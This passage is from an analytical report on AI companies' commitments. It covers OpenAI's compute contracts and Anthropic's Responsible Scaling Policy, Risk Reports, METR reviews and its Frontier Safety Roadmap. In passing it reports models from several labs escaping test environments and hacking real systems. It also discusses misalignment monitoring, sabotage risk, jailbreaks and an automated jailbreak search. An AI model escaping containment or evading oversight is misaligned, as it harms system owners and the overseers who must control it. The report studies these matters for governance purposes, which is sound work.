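| September 2025 | Oracle | About $300 billion | None announced |
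| September 2025 | Nvidia | Up to $100 billion invested in OpenAI, for 10 GW | Replaced in February 2026 by a $30 billion share purchase |
| October 2025 | AMD | About 6 GW, worth tens of billions | None announced |
| October 2025 | Microsoft | $250 billion | None announced |
| November 2025 | Amazon | $38 billion | Raised by $100 billion in February 2026 |
| August 2026 | SB Energy, a SoftBank company | Ohio campus of 8 or 10 GW | Nvidia's proposed guarantee cut by more than half |

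Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, puts the Ohio deal at 10 GW, while Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, puts it at 8 GW, with a first phase of 4.25 GW. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, invested $1.5 billion in SB Energy. It had also proposed to guarantee up to $250 billion tied to the project, but reduced that to less than $120 billion, according to Patrizio (2026) in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*.

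OpenAI's overall spending plans have also changed a great deal. In November 2025 Altman spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year. In February 2026 the company gave investors a figure of $600 billion up to 2030, or about $120 billion a year. By July it was showing investors a figure of $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. If the July figure covers the same years, the yearly rate is back to about $171 billion. The total rose by 43% in five months, more than twice the margin in Ansoff's 20% rule.

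### Which parts bind OpenAI

Deals with the same headline sum can create very different obligations. Suppose a company announces a five-year, $50 billion deal for computing. If the contract sets a minimum payment of $10 billion a year, the company owes that money even if it uses none of the computing. If $50 billion is the most it may order, it might owe almost nothing. If the deal is only a letter of intent, which records that two companies hope to agree, it usually owes nothing.

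AIStockWire counted $730.4 billion in signed contracts for OpenAI in November 2026, at face value and including such upper limits. Oracle and Microsoft account for about three-quarters of the total. For most of it, nobody has disclosed when OpenAI could cancel, because OpenAI has made no public filing of its own. Anthropic has made one because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's $671.5 billion as non-cancelable, including minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic can still leave those contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and does not repair it.

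Suppliers' accounts give some indirect evidence of how firm OpenAI's commitments are. American companies report the value of contracted work they have not yet delivered, and they should leave out sums that a customer can cancel without a real penalty. In January 2026 Microsoft put this backlog at $625 billion and said about 45% of it, or roughly $281 billion, came from OpenAI, so Microsoft evidently treated the $250 billion as a firm obligation.

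A firm obligation still depends on the customer's ability to pay. In its July presentation, OpenAI projected that it would burn through $278 billion in cash, less than it had projected earlier, and it needs investors to supply that money. If they stopped, Oracle could sue, but it might prefer a smaller or slower contract to bankrupting a customer for whom it had built data centres. Westinghouse broke its uranium contracts in the 1970s even though they were binding and breaking them was expensive.

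### Why some of these plans held

The obvious weakness of the 20% pledge is that no one could sue to enforce it, since neither the researchers nor the public had a contract for the chips. Even Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, failed when he sued for $150 billion over its move away from its original charitable purpose. A jury rejected his suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). That case was not about the 20% pledge, but someone relying on a blog post would probably have a weaker claim than Musk did.

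Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI is good evidence that contracts matter. The plan had a clear measure (gigawatts), promised growth, and had the public support of both companies' chief executives. But it rested on a letter of intent, and within five months a much smaller deal had replaced it. OpenAI's signed contracts with Microsoft and Amazon have not shrunk, as far as is publicly known, and Amazon's grew.

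Yet OpenAI reached the intern goal without any contract, so a company can meet such a goal without an outside party who can sue. Commercial interest was probably the main reason OpenAI met this one. It needed better coding agents to sell and to use, whereas chips given to Superalignment could not serve customers or train the next product. Campbell made a related point at the trial when OpenAI's lawyer suggested that AI development needs huge amounts of compute. She agreed that commercial products did, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

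The pause in July is an exception to the commercial explanation, since OpenAI delayed its own best models. But it lasted only two weeks, and an incident had just shown that the danger was real. Superalignment required a lasting share of chips to deal with a danger that was years away. Companies seem able to make sacrifices like OpenAI's in July, but this is little evidence of whether they would make the larger one that Superalignment required.

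A clear measure seems to have helped the intern goal less than one might think, because OpenAI could choose how to define it. It might have helped the compute pledge more. If the announcement had given a number of chips for each quarter, Leike could have cited it in the allocation meetings, and Altman would have had to refuse it openly.

The effect of a sponsor who stays is the hardest to judge. Brockman, whom Fortune called OpenAI's "builder-in-chief", has backed the data centre programme since it began, while Sutskever lost his influence four months after launching Superalignment. But executives also tend to stay with projects that are getting money. Some sources blamed the shortages on Sutskever's absence, though one remembered them from the beginning. Only OpenAI's 2023 allocation records could show who was right.

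The contracts have also been tested less than the pledge. Most date from the autumn of 2025, and OpenAI has been able to raise money ever since. The Oracle contract, the largest, was due to start only in 2027, so most of the bills have not yet come due.

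## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's managers could refuse the Superalignment team's requests because nobody had to apply the 20% pledge when allocating chips. Anthropic tied its safety promises to decisions it could not avoid, about training and releasing each new model. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. In February 2026 it dropped the best-known promise, to pause if its safeguards were not ready, but it still held back a new model nine months later.

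### The 2023 design

When Anthropic wrote the policy, language models were mostly chat programs, and the dangers it had in mind did not yet exist. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explains that it therefore used if-then commitments, which required stricter safeguards once a model had certain capabilities. Some safeguards had to stop customers from misusing the model, and others had to stop thieves from copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the company's filters.

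Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Level 2 applied to the models of the time and level 3 to more capable ones. The company described both in detail and left level 4 and above mostly blank, expecting to fill them in once it knew more.

The promise to pause gave the levels force. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before a model reached that level. It allowed itself an exception for an "extreme emergency", in which a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic also created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties now include approving decisions to develop and release models, a power that neither Shell's scenario planners nor the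 analysts of programme budgeting had.

To catch models before they became dangerous, Anthropic promised to test them whenever effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests also had to leave a sixfold buffer, so that they gave a warning once a model reached a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. Suppose that point is 700 units. The tests should then give a warning from about 117 units. If Anthropic tests a model at 116 units and finds nothing, it must test again by 464 units, when there is still time to act. With only a threefold buffer, the warning would start at about 233 units, and a model tested at 232 could grow to 928 before the next test, far past the danger point.

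Anthropic also hoped that rivals would copy the policy, and that a model reaching a threshold would give the company evidence to persuade governments to act. It expected that one company could not build some of the later safeguards alone, and hoped governments would be helping by then.

### Biological weapons, from test to safeguard

The threshold that has mattered most in practice concerns biological and chemical weapons. As currently worded, it covers AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

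Anthropic starts with quick tests of a model's knowledge, and its models now pass most of them. A model that answers hard questions about viruses may still be little help to a novice doing the physical work, so the company also supported a large trial of practical laboratory tasks. The results of such trials are hard to interpret. Suppose 40 volunteers attempt a harmless task that resembles one step in making a pathogen, half of them with the model's help. Five of the 20 unaided volunteers succeed (25%), as do eight of the 20 with help (40%). With so few people, the true effect of the help could be anything from a 14-point decrease in the success rate to a 44-point increase. With 200 people in each group, the same percentages would narrow the range to an increase of 6 to 24 points. Anthropic says these studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

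When the evidence is this unclear, the outcome depends on what the company has to prove. In 2023 Anthropic relied on tests specified in advance. From October 2024 it had to make the case that a model was still far enough from the threshold, so an ambiguous result counted against releasing the model without the stricter safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic activated level 3 for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model had crossed the threshold.

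In an October 2024 entry in the policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) described the extensive safeguards it planned to build. Classifiers, small AI models trained to spot dangerous content, would read questions and answers as they appeared and block some of them. A cheap model would scan finished conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Staff would vet customers who needed looser filters, and would quickly repair the system when someone found a jailbreak, a way around its protections. To protect the model weights, Anthropic would require more than one person to approve access, allow only approved software on staff computers, and plant decoy weight files to expose intruders.

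Anthropic called these plans non-binding, but about seven months later it had level 3 safeguards running, and it credits the policy with forcing it to build better classifiers. This is the company's own account, but it has better support than most claims of this kind because a dated plan came before the action and a model's release depended on the result. Williams and Freund add that Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, stressed how much effort the level 3 protections had taken.

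Anthropic might have built the classifiers without a policy, since a biological attack that used its model would be ruinous. Some rivals have built similar classifiers, but Anthropic thinks its example encouraged rivals to adopt policies like its own. If so, the rivals' classifiers are not evidence of what a company would do without a policy.

### Rules that changed when Anthropic reached them

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four lapses. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It had replaced some placeholder autonomy tests without revising the policy, though an ambiguous rule may have required a revision. Some evaluations left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one subject, Anthropic had not designed the tests to give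 the sixfold buffer, because nobody knew how to measure it with confidence.

Anthropic judged that none of these cases had put anyone at much risk, and outsiders would probably never have heard of the three-day delay if it had not told them. But it changed the rule in three of the four cases. It extended the interval from three months to six, clarified the ambiguity about the tests, and replaced the sixfold buffer with rough estimates. Anthropic explained that frequent deadlines had left teams too little time for thorough testing and better methods, which is a sensible reason for a longer interval, though a three-day delay hardly required an extra three months.

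The table lists every revision up to July 2026.

| Version | Date | Main change | Reason Anthropic gave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Testing every six months; a case that a model is far from the threshold replaces fixed tests | Better testing; fixed tests go out of date |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; promise to define the next level's tests in advance dropped | Thresholds do not fall neatly into levels |
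| 2.2 | May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by many users is the greater danger |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Promise to pause dropped; company plans separated from advice to the industry | One company cannot keep the overall risk low |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | AI research threshold means doubled progress, not doubled productivity; freedom to pause made explicit | Readers found the wording unclear |
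| 3.2 | April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers | None stated |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons rewritten around scarce human expertise | Closer match to the danger |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | AI research threshold requires that overall progress speeds up; fewer staff see unredacted reports | Aimed at runaway acceleration; some information too sensitive to share widely |

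The Long-Term Benefit Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose its board. Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, and version 3.4 was still current.

Version 2.2 looks worst on timing. About a week before activating level 3, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that level 3 security had to stop. Until then, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that amateurs would carry out biological attacks using a jailbreak available to thousands of users, not a stolen model. That is probably right about amateurs, but the change let Anthropic declare the standard met without defending against a skilled employee, and it came just when the old wording would have been tested.

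### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins with what the company calls a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on what all AI developers do. If one stops to build safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

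Anthropic gave other reasons in the accompanying post. Capability thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected, so its own uncertainty weakened its case to other companies and governments. US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The higher levels might also be impossible for one company to reach alone. In a report on protecting model weights, RAND had judged its top security level, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined levels 4 and 5 loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would betray the purpose of the policy.

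The argument that thresholds are ambiguous is the weaker of the two. In May 2025 Anthropic was unsure whether its model had crossed the capability threshold and built the safeguards anyway, at what it calls a reasonable cost. At higher levels, the main obstacle is the cost of the safeguards. The argument about competitors is stronger, but it holds only if the company making it is more careful than those that would overtake it, and any developer can believe that about itself.

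For each threshold, Anthropic now lists the measures it will take whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its level 3 protections. It separately lists the measures it thinks the whole industry should take, such as security that could withstand well-funded attackers. It will argue for these industry-wide measures, but it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models "highly capable" enough to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures match theirs. Neither promise applies in the most likely situation, where several companies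 are close together and at least one is careless. If Anthropic then goes ahead mainly because its rivals are no safer, the board and the Trust must approve its report on the risks.

Version 2.0 had already weakened the promise to pause by widening the emergency exception, so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund note that this made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. They also report that many readers thought the pause was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

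Version 3.0 also removed a threshold that Anthropic was close to reaching. Under the old policy, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher would have required the company to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Version 3.0 followed two weeks later and kept only a higher threshold. Anthropic had been preparing the rewrite for much longer than that, so the Opus finding can't have prompted it. Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered much of what the old rule would have required.

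### The critics and GovAI

Williams and Freund, writing for themselves rather than for GovAI, disliked the new version at first but came to view it moderately favourably. They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a believable signal of real danger because it is costly, while a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release would attract much less attention. They also feared that other companies, many of which had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, would copy the retreat without the new reporting.

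The loss of the promise to pause troubled them less than it troubled some other readers, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They thought dropping the promise openly was better than keeping it and either falling behind or using the exception, which would have tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. They gave Anthropic credit for leaving its existing safeguards in place and for two new documents, a list of safety goals with dates and a regular Risk Report. But Anthropic still set its own goals, judged its own progress and chose what to redact. They suggested it could have promised a minimum number of staff to work on the goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain level.

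Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that the policy's central principle is trust, because the company can change the text at any time and relies on a "strong argument" instead of fixed requirements. The earlier versions also depended on trust, as the list of revisions shows, but their fixed requirements at least made each retreat visible.

Williams and Freund also report an argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a higher threshold met, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. By this reasoning, Anthropic would be more candid once a declaration had less severe consequences, and in November 2026 it was.

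### Outside reviews of the Risk Reports

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks going ahead is justified. If these reports are to replace a pause, someone outside the company needs to be able to say when the reasoning is bad. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has done most of this outside review.

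Anthropic argued in its first report, from February 2026, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supported its case on misalignment (models pursuing goals that people did not intend) with eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the misbehaviour it knows about does little expected harm, and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough.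 They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

This agreement will not last, because it rests on the one claim that will weaken as models improve. It also came from a fairly light review based only on the unredacted report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it. The company made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

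### The AI research threshold

The remaining promises to delay depend on the threshold for AI research. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model meets this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within five times what they cost. The threshold is also met if the rate of AI progress doubles, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

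Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much compute each year and make their methods three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because they also need chips and time for experiments to finish. In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if progress were steady only because AI tools were making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

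Anthropic disclosed how close it was to the threshold in the registration statement it had to file with the Securities and Exchange Commission for its planned share sale. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the earlier two filings with another amendment, filed on 10 November, in which Anthropic had determined that it met the threshold on the basis of its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". On 9 November, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two findings are consistent because the policy allows Anthropic to count expected as well as observed progress.

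Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The finding may have appeared in the filing first because investors can sue over a misleading registration statement, while nobody has an obvious way to sue over the policy.

Anthropic's earlier figures were very close to the threshold. In the public version of its August Risk Report, it wrote that AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold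 by then. METR calculated from the private report's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is about 1.5%, much smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. METR released a wider study the same day, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The study found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Cotra (2026) read the same study and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She works at METR but took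 no part in the study and had not seen the unredacted version.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on far more access than the October review, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. That is a fair concern if the worry is a race, but the redactions leave readers with a conclusion about the policy's most important threshold and few of the forecasts behind it.

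### What the finding changed

Very little changed at once. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. Its plan at this point includes ambitious security projects, central records of all important AI development, searches of those records for misconduct by people or AI systems, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. Anthropic had been working on most of these anyway. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026) records that one planned item, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that beats the company's public bounty programme, was complete by 6 October.

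The much tougher list, which includes security against well-resourced attackers and protection against malicious insiders, is only advice to the industry. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to develop level 4 safeguards before moving ahead with its next model. The company was freer to declare the threshold met because doing so no longer required it to stop.

It is unclear whether the November finding triggers the outside review the policy requires. If a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, Anthropic must have an outsider review the report. The policy defines such a model as one that crosses the AI research threshold. The finding concerned the company's pace of progress and its future models, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed the threshold. METR is reviewing the reports anyway, but that arrangement depends more on its agreements with Anthropic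 than on this clause.

In the 2 November amendment, Anthropic also admitted that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. The sixfold buffer of 2023 was supposed to prevent this. By allowing itself to count expected progress, Anthropic can act before the measurements arrive, but it then has to rely on its own forecasts.

### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had postponed the release of its latest model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes this as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Anthropic had found that its classifiers for blocking misuse were not good enough for a more capable model,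 and gave itself six more weeks to improve them. The company had also limited its employees' use of a new model while it strengthened monitoring, and planned to experiment with waiting two weeks before using its most advanced models to train their successors.

The delay followed a summer in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped from test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. That July, OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks after an attack on its own infrastructure. Anthropic's delay was longer and kept a finished product from paying customers. It cost the company less than it might have because Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 only weeks before.

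This is good evidence that Anthropic will delay a model for safety reasons without being forced to. A month earlier, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded from the filing that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A six-week delay is much shorter than the slowdown he had in mind, but it is more than he expected Anthropic to do alone.

It is weaker evidence that the policy caused the delay. None of the conditions under which Anthropic still promises to wait seems to have applied. The company had named hacking among the dangers, but the policy has no threshold for it. The previous policy had only listed cyber operations as a capability under assessment, and version 3.0 removed that listing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive presents the company's recent steps as a voluntary start on five principles he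 wants Congress to write into law, including "speed limits" on AI systems that improve themselves. He calls a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. A visible sacrifice helps that campaign and does no harm to a company trying to reassure investors about risk.

The policy may still have contributed indirectly. Level 3 made classifiers a condition of release in 2025, and by the following year Anthropic had staff to measure whether the classifiers worked, a standard to judge them by, and executives used to being told to delay launches. Version 3.4 adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the formal promises do not cover. Anthropic's internal records of the decision would show whether anyone cited the policy.

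Amodei said the delay could continue if he was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". He gave no measure of what would satisfy him. But staff from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now work inside Anthropic with access similar to employees', so for the first time some outsiders may be able to see how the company decides.

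## Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, goal by goal

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has also required it to publish safety goals with target dates, in a document called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic logs changes to the goals and archives the old wording, so anyone can compare what the company set out to do with what it later reported. Outsiders could not do this with General Electric's plans or Shell's six-year plans.

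Anthropic says on the roadmap page that many of the goals need people in different departments, with different managers, to work together. It hopes that announcing the goals will act as a "forcing function", a pressure that gets people to do work they might otherwise put off. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges that such work may require several departments to give something up, and that it can conflict with the company's short-term need to sell products and keep up with rivals.

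Anthropic calls these public goals, "not hard commitments". If it misses one, it must discuss the failure in a Risk Report. Williams and Freund note that the company said falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. Anthropic also promises to try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. But no model's release depends on meeting any of the goals. Mowshowitz read the whole policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

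### Twelve goals and their dates

Anthropic set eight goals in February. One of them, to start ambitious security projects, led to two dated projects in April, and the company added two policy goals in October. Counting every dated item separately gives twelve. The table draws on the roadmap's log and Anthropic's archive, *Previous goals*. Mowshowitz copied six of the target dates soon after publication, and they match.

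| Goal | Set in 2026 | First target date | Days ahead | Later changes | Status on 5 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start one to three security research projects | 19 February | 1 April 2026 | 41 | None | Two begun; logged 2 April |
| Report on data retention | 19 February | 1 April 2026 | 41 | None | Finished 29 March; no successor goal |
| Proposals for policymakers | 19 February | 1 July 2026 | 132 | None | Judged fulfilled 8 July |
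| Keep training in line with Claude's constitution | 19 February | 1 October 2026 | 224 | Reworded 10 July | Partly met; retired 19 October |
| Automated search for jailbreaks | 19 February | 1 January 2027 | 316 | None | Finished 6 October |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 19 February | 1 January 2027 | 316 | None | Open |
| Central records of AI development | 19 February | 1 January 2027 | 316 | None | Open |
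| Security improvements across the company | 19 February | 1 July 2027 | 497 | Two areas added 19 October | Open |
| Isolated research environment, phase 1 | 2 April | 15 May 2026 | 43 | Moved to 30 September | Judged broadly achieved, without the physical controls |
| Check which model produced an output | 2 April | 30 September 2026 | 181 | Renamed | Judged achieved |
| Proposal on embedded evaluators | 19 October | 15 December 2026 | 57 | None | Open |
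| Proposal on the pace of AI development | 19 October | 15 January 2027 | 88 | None | Open |

Anthropic judges that it has achieved six of the twelve goals. It has retired one, and the other five are still open. It moved only one target date, by four and a half months, for a goal it has since marked as achieved.

Anthropic met six of its seven closed goals, a high rate, but four of those six required it only to choose, list or write something. The other two, the jailbreak search and the check on outputs, required a working system.

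### About five months ahead

Anthropic set the median goal 157 days, or about five months, before its target date. The most distant target was 497 days away, or about 16 months, and no other was more than a year away. The roadmap is therefore not a multi-year plan. The time allowed for goals has also shortened, from a median of 270 days for the eight set in February.

The roadmap is closer to the yearly objectives that the Nixon White House collected from federal agencies than to a corporate five-year plan. But its short deadlines make it harder for a company to put off results to the third or fourth year, as the divisions Eliasson studied did.

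A year is also a long time in this industry. Mowshowitz, who complained of "aspirational goals on long timelines", estimated that a new model came out about every two months. At that rate, eight models would appear between the first roadmap and its last target date.

Anthropic does make longer plans elsewhere. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it announced that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluators who work inside AI companies. OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher was more than two years away when Altman announced it. But these plans concern spending and capabilities. OpenAI's one long-range safety goal, set in 2023, had a single four-year deadline and no intermediate steps. Anthropic, like Williams and Freund, hopes that other developers will publish their own safety goals. These would help readers judge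 whether Anthropic's goals are as ambitious as it believes.

### The security research projects

In February Anthropic listed several possible security projects, including continuous vetting of staff in high-risk jobs and a system in which even its own researchers would never handle a model's weights directly. It promised to start one to three of them by 1 April, and on 2 April it recorded two as started.

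One goal was a mock research environment, a very small copy of the company's main systems kept under extreme security, with networks cut off from the outside. Phase 1, an inventory of the components and a first analysis of costs and timelines, was due on 15 May. Ten days before that deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September. The company wanted the resources for its wider security upgrade, and early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. Anthropic gave these reasons before it missed the date, which makes them more believable. However, its May version of the roadmap mistakenly gave the date for this work as 15 September, and the company corrected this only on 29 July.

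In October Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had made the inventory, and had also built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. It largely left out the physical security controls included in the project's description "in favor of other work". On a literal reading, the dated promise covered only the inventory and the analysis, so Anthropic probably met it by the revised date.

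The other project was a defence against intruders who alter or replace a model after training. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights. It also began signing all its internal model traffic, which means attaching a code that exposes later tampering. The signing has already caught one rare, harmless fault. The company originally called the project "provable inference" and now uses the weaker term "inference verification", because it thinks there are several ways to get the same assurance.

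### The data retention report and the policy proposals

Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention", under which it doesn't keep their data. This protects confidential information but makes misuse harder to detect. The February goal was to write an internal report on how better retention rules could strengthen the company's safeguards. Staff finished the report three days early.

Anthropic had promised that within six weeks of the report it would either set a new goal or announce that it would not. On 5 May it announced that it would not set one. It had started a major project on data retention for certain future models, and thought a public date unnecessary because "other internal processes will provide adequate forcing functions". That may be true, but outsiders lost the means to check on a project that Anthropic considered major. If internal processes are enough for this project,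 they may have been enough for some of the other goals too.

The policy goal, due on 1 July, was to publish ambitious proposals for managing AI risks around the world, with requirements that would become stricter as the risks grew. On 8 July Anthropic logged that its Advanced AI Framework fulfilled the goal. The log doesn't give the framework's publication date, so it is unclear from the log whether Anthropic met the deadline. By October Anthropic had found a gap in the framework, which concentrated on blocking or deterring the release of dangerous systems. The company now thought governments might also need to control how fast developers build them.

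### The automated search for jailbreaks

Anthropic runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find jailbreaks. The company's February goal was to develop an internal method, probably automated, that would find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the bounty hunters combined. It had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding.

The comparison used bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September 2026. The automated system attacked three generations of classifiers with the same eight questions the bounty hunters had faced, for a total of 24 question-classifier pairs. It beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and tied in one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

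The same eight questions recur across the 24 pairs and the classifiers are probably similar, so the pairs are not independent tests. But even if only the eight questions counted as independent tests, and machine and human were equally likely to do better on each, the machine would do better on all eight about once in 256 tries. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation.

The test was a little narrower than the goal because it covered only the biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic also compared its system with the best single submission for each pair. That is a demanding standard when hundreds of people take part, but a large group may also find a greater variety of jailbreaks, and a defender needs to know about all of them. Anthropic judged its findings more substantial taken together, and it plans to publish more detail. Even so, this is the best supported success on the list, because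 Anthropic wrote down the test in February and reported the numbers in October, almost three months before the deadline.

### The alignment goal

The goal Anthropic retired concerned Claude's constitution, which describes the kind of entity Anthropic wants Claude to be. Results differed across the goal's several parts.

Anthropic promised to keep the public text of the constitution up to date with the one it uses internally. It first set a deadline of 90 days after "relevant internal updates", then in July changed this to 90 days after deploying a model trained on the new text, inside or outside the company. If staff revise the constitution on 1 March and deploy a model trained on it on 1 June, the public version is due by 30 May under the first wording and by 30 August under the second. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but it can also give the company much more time. The company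 reports that the public text is up to date.

Anthropic had also promised to check a representative sample of its training data against the constitution. It ran the check, found nothing that its existing reviews had not already caught, and stopped doing it routinely. A later run flagged nothing. Stopping a redundant check is sensible, but the reviewer was Claude, and the goal covered only serious conflicts that Claude could detect. The results are therefore weak evidence about conflicts Claude would miss.

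Anthropic's alignment assessments, which look for worrying patterns in a model's behavior, now measure agreement with the constitution. They also draw on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. This part of the goal seems to have gone well, although Anthropic had been less confident about it than about the rest.

Anthropic admitted that it fell short in testing its own arguments that its models are safe. It had said it would test them thoroughly, for example by training some models to misbehave and checking whether its methods exposed them. It did some of this work and published the findings, "though not as extensively as we had intended".

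Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, 18 days after the target date, while it considered which goals are most effective for alignment. Alignment, one of the four areas the roadmap is supposed to cover, now has no dated goal, only a continuing promise to update the constitution. That same month, METR found Anthropic's report on misalignment far from adequate for ruling out the danger. Anthropic was open about its shortfall, but even if it thought the old goal was badly designed, it could have kept the unfinished part and given it a new date.

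### Who does the grading

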